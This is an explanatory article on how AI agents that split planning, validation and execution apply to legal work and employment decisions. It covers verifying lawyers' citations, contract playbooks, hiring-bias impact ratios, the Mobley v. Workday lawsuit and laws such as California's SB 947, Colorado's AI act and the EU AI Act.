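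A model validator could read the judgment and might notice the difference, but it might also make the same mistake as the model that wrote the brief, since models' errors tend to overlap. Code can make the opposite error and reject a genuine case because its database lacks it. For example, a search of the law reports would not find Garfield's own victory, because the judgment is unreported.

### Checking a contract against a playbook

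Companies that review many contracts often keep a playbook that lists the terms they will accept, the compromises they allow and the points that need a lawyer. An agent could use the playbook in the same three stages. A model proposes changes to a supplier's draft, a validator compares the result with the playbook, and separate software sends the approved version.

Suppose the playbook requires payment terms of 30 to 60 days and a supplier liability cap of at least £1 million. If clause 8 allows 45 days and clause 12 sets the cap at £2 million, code can approve both numbers. But clause 19 might say that the supplier owes nothing for late delivery. The cap would still meet the rule, but the buyer could recover nothing for the loss it fears most.

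The playbook's author could add a rule against such exclusions, but a program would have to recognise them however the supplier's lawyer worded them. So the system also needs a model or a person to read the whole contract, and unfamiliar clauses should go to a lawyer by default.

### The lawyer remains responsible

Professional rules do not let a lawyer pass responsibility to the validator. The SRA holds Garfield's named solicitors responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong. English courts take the same view of firms that use AI for research. Slaughter and May report that a tribunal in *Munir* warned lawyers to check AI output rigorously or face referral to the SRA. In *Cork v Smith*, the large firm Pinsent Masons referred itself after misleading the High Court with the results of an AI search.

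California has put such duties into law with Senate Bill 574, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. A lawyer may use generative AI but "shall not delegate the practice of law" to it, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts Rules Governing Lawyers’ Use Of Generative AI* (2026). The lawyer must take reasonable steps to verify the output and tell the court about the use of AI in documents submitted to it.

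A stricter rule applies to citations. A lawyer responsible for a court filing must personally verify every citation in it, whether the citation came from AI, a colleague or an old brief. Mondaq interprets this to mean the lawyer cannot rely solely on somebody else's check. A program that looks up citations can save time by catching invented cases early, but under that interpretation its approval would not satisfy the law. Law firms normally share responsibility for their lawyers' violations, according to Arnold & Porter's *California's New AI Law* (2026).

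An agent that files documents in California would therefore need the lawyer's approval, bound to the final text and every citation in it.

The statute does not define "delegate". Mondaq suggests that highly automated firms can keep operating, but their lawyers need to make real decisions at the points that matter. As with any approval, the decision record could not show whether the lawyer had understood the judgment.

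### A job application

There is less public evidence about employment decisions, and little of it shows employers separating all three roles. Surveys cited in CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools* found that more than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring. But a company that uses a tool to sort applications may have no separate component that checks the result.

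An invented case shows what such a component could do. An applicant for an accounting job has ten years' experience and a 14-month gap in her employment history. The planner reads her application and proposes a structured action: reject applicant 318 because she lacks continuous recent experience. The validator applies three rules.

| Rule | What the validator looks up | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Required notice | Whether the employer told her beforehand that it uses the software | Allow |
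| Permitted data | Whether the planner used age, health or other forbidden fields | Allow |
| Human sign-off | Whether a recruiter has approved this rejection | Ask |

The recruiter sees the reason, agrees and approves the rejection. The executor then sends it with any explanation the law requires. It cannot send a different decision or write to another applicant.

She was having treatment for cancer during those 14 months. The planner never read a health record, so it followed the rule on permitted data, but the gap in her employment gave it much of the same information. A recruiter might have asked her about the gap, though probably not one with hundreds of rejections to approve that afternoon.

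### What 300 separate checks can miss

Suppose 400 people apply, and half of them have had a long-term illness. The planner proposes to reject everyone with an employment gap of more than a year and to advance one in three of the others, whatever their medical history.

| | No long-term illness | Long-term illness |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Rejected because of a gap | 20 | 80 |
| Remaining | 180 | 120 |
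| Advanced to interview | 60 | 40 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 20% |

All 300 rejections could pass the validator's three rules. The difference appears only when somebody adds up the results. Auditors often divide one group's selection rate by the rate of the most successful group, which gives the impact ratio:

20% / 30% = 0.67

A common rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' selection rates as a warning. If 30% of one group and 20% of the other advance, the ratio is about 0.67. With 200 people in each group, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the true rates were equal. With 20 in each group, six people would advance from one and four from the other, which could easily be chance, so a small employer may never have enough applicants to tell.

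The ratio gives the employer a reason to examine the rule about gaps, but it does not prove unlawful discrimination, because the employer may be able to show that the job requires recent experience.

A validator could keep running totals for each group of applicants, much as a broker's software counts all of a customer's orders against one credit limit. It would need data on which group each applicant belongs to, which the planner should not have. The employer would have to store this data separately, and many applicants would decline to disclose an illness.

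If the ratio fell too low, the validator could hold further rejections while staff reviewed the criterion. It should not approve more people from one group to raise the ratio, because changing individual results based on group membership can itself be unlawful.

### When a ranking becomes a decision

The lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* raises the question of who makes hiring decisions when software sorts applicants. Workday sells HR software that companies use to process job applications. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2026), the plaintiffs say that its tools evaluated and ranked applicants and automatically rejected some of them. They allege that this disadvantaged older people, people with disabilities and certain racial groups, among others. Workday told CNA that the claims are false and that its tools assess only job qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

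On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed most of the disputed claims to continue. The applicants can sue under California's anti-discrimination law even if they live elsewhere and applied for jobs outside the state, because they allege that Workday designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. One claim, similar to the invented case above, alleges that the software screens out people with disabilities by relying on indirect signs such as gaps in employment.

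The judge did not decide whether the software does this. As Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (2026) explains, the ruling on that claim was about whether an earlier order allowed the applicant to add the new allegations. The judge dismissed another applicant's new claim of racial bias because she had not asked permission to add it.

Workday's defence and the applicants' complaint could both be partly right. Suppose a tool ranks 400 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 50. The tool has rejected nobody and cannot send rejection letters. But the other 350 have lost their chance because of its ranking, and no validator received a proposal to reject them. An employer that wants a real check would have to require approval for leaving someone off the shortlist, or at least have people read a random sample of the low-ranked applications.

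### A dismissal

Software that monitors workers is also common. In an OECD survey cited in ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026), 90% of American managers and 79% of European managers said their firm had at least one tool that automates part of management.

Suppose attendance software flags a warehouse worker in California who missed 11 of the last 40 shifts. A planner proposes dismissal for chronic absence. From July 1, 2027, California's SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, will govern what the employer can do next. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the text, which would give a validator these rules:

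1. **No sole reliance.** Deny a dismissal that rests only on the software's output.
2. **Corroboration.** If the employer relies primarily on the output, a person must confirm the decision from the underlying data or other relevant information.
3. **Failed corroboration.** Deny if the person cannot confirm the output or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.
4. **Notice.** Hold the dismissal until a separate written notice is ready to go out with it. The notice must say that the employer relied primarily on the software and that a person confirmed the result. It must also name a contact and state that the employer cannot retaliate.

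The reviewer finds in the worker's personnel file that protected family leave covered eight of the 11 absences. The remaining three do not amount to chronic absence, so the validator denies the dismissal and the executor sends nothing. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives a similar example of how the law should work.

A reviewer who looked only at the timecards would have counted 11 absences and confirmed the software's conclusion. The law seems to allow such a review, because it lets the reviewer use the same data as the software. Firing someone for taking protected leave would still break other laws, but the review would not have prevented it. An employer should make the reviewer consult a second source. Code can also compare each absence with the leave records before anyone proposes a dismissal.

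National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) notes that SB 947 does not define "primarily relies". An employer might argue that the software only flagged the worker and that a manager made the decision. If the state brings a case and shows that the employer used such software, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the software or that it followed the rules. The decision record would be the employer's main evidence, so the record should include which files the reviewer opened and what those files showed.

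The fine is 500 dollars per violation, and the state can also seek punitive damages in court. The law does not cover workers whose union contract explicitly waives it and protects them in other ways.

SB 947 covers only discipline and dismissal, so it does not help the rejected accounting applicant. A broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would also have covered hiring, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026).

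### What employers have to do, and when

None of the four main laws in the table requires an employer to separate planner, validator and executor. Their requirements cover notice, human review, records and audits, and an employer could meet most of them with a single program and a careful HR department.

| Law | Decisions covered | What the process must include | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Hiring and promotion | An independent bias audit within the past year, a published summary, and notice at least ten business days before use | Enforced since July 2023 |
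| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal | Notice before use, an explanation within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, human review on request, and records kept for three years | January 1, 2027 |
| California, SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal | Human corroboration and written notice if the employer relies primarily on software | July 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Hiring, promotion, dismissal, allocation of tasks by personal traits or behaviour, and monitoring | Effective human oversight, automatic logs, and notice to workers and applicants | December 2, 2027 |

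The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. For systems used in the areas listed in Annex III, which include employment, education, credit and policing, the duties now apply from December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, they apply from August 2, 2028. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks, but never one that profiles people, so a program that ranks applicants by their likely performance could not use the exemption. If a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly harms someone, that person can also ask the employer to explain the system's role in it.

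Of these laws, only New York City's is built around the group comparison that a case-by-case validator misses. The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law sets no minimum ratio. It also doesn't require ratios for disability or age, so an audit could comply fully and still miss the effect of the rule about employment gaps. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other factors.

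Colorado's law covers more tools. It applies whenever software "materially influences" a decision, and ranking or scoring can be enough, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). It excludes software that only summarises applications for a person to read, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* (2026). An employer could therefore avoid the law by having its planner summarise applications without recommending anything. But a summary that emphasised the 14-month gap could influence the recruiter nearly as much as a low score.

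The right to human review could help the accounting applicant more than the checks made before her rejection, because she could explain the gap to someone able to reverse the decision. The notice matters because she would have to know the right exists. Mondaq's *Colorado Overhauls Its AI Law* (2026) advises employers to set up a review process in which people can override the software. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so she could not sue under it.

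The date when Colorado will start enforcing the law is uncertain. The law replaces a stricter 2024 act that never took effect and that Elon Musk's company xAI challenged in court in April 2026. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on October 8 that enforcement was suspended because of that lawsuit and that the attorney general had scheduled an October 26 hearing on detailed rules. Those rules could settle practical points such as where an employer must post its notice.
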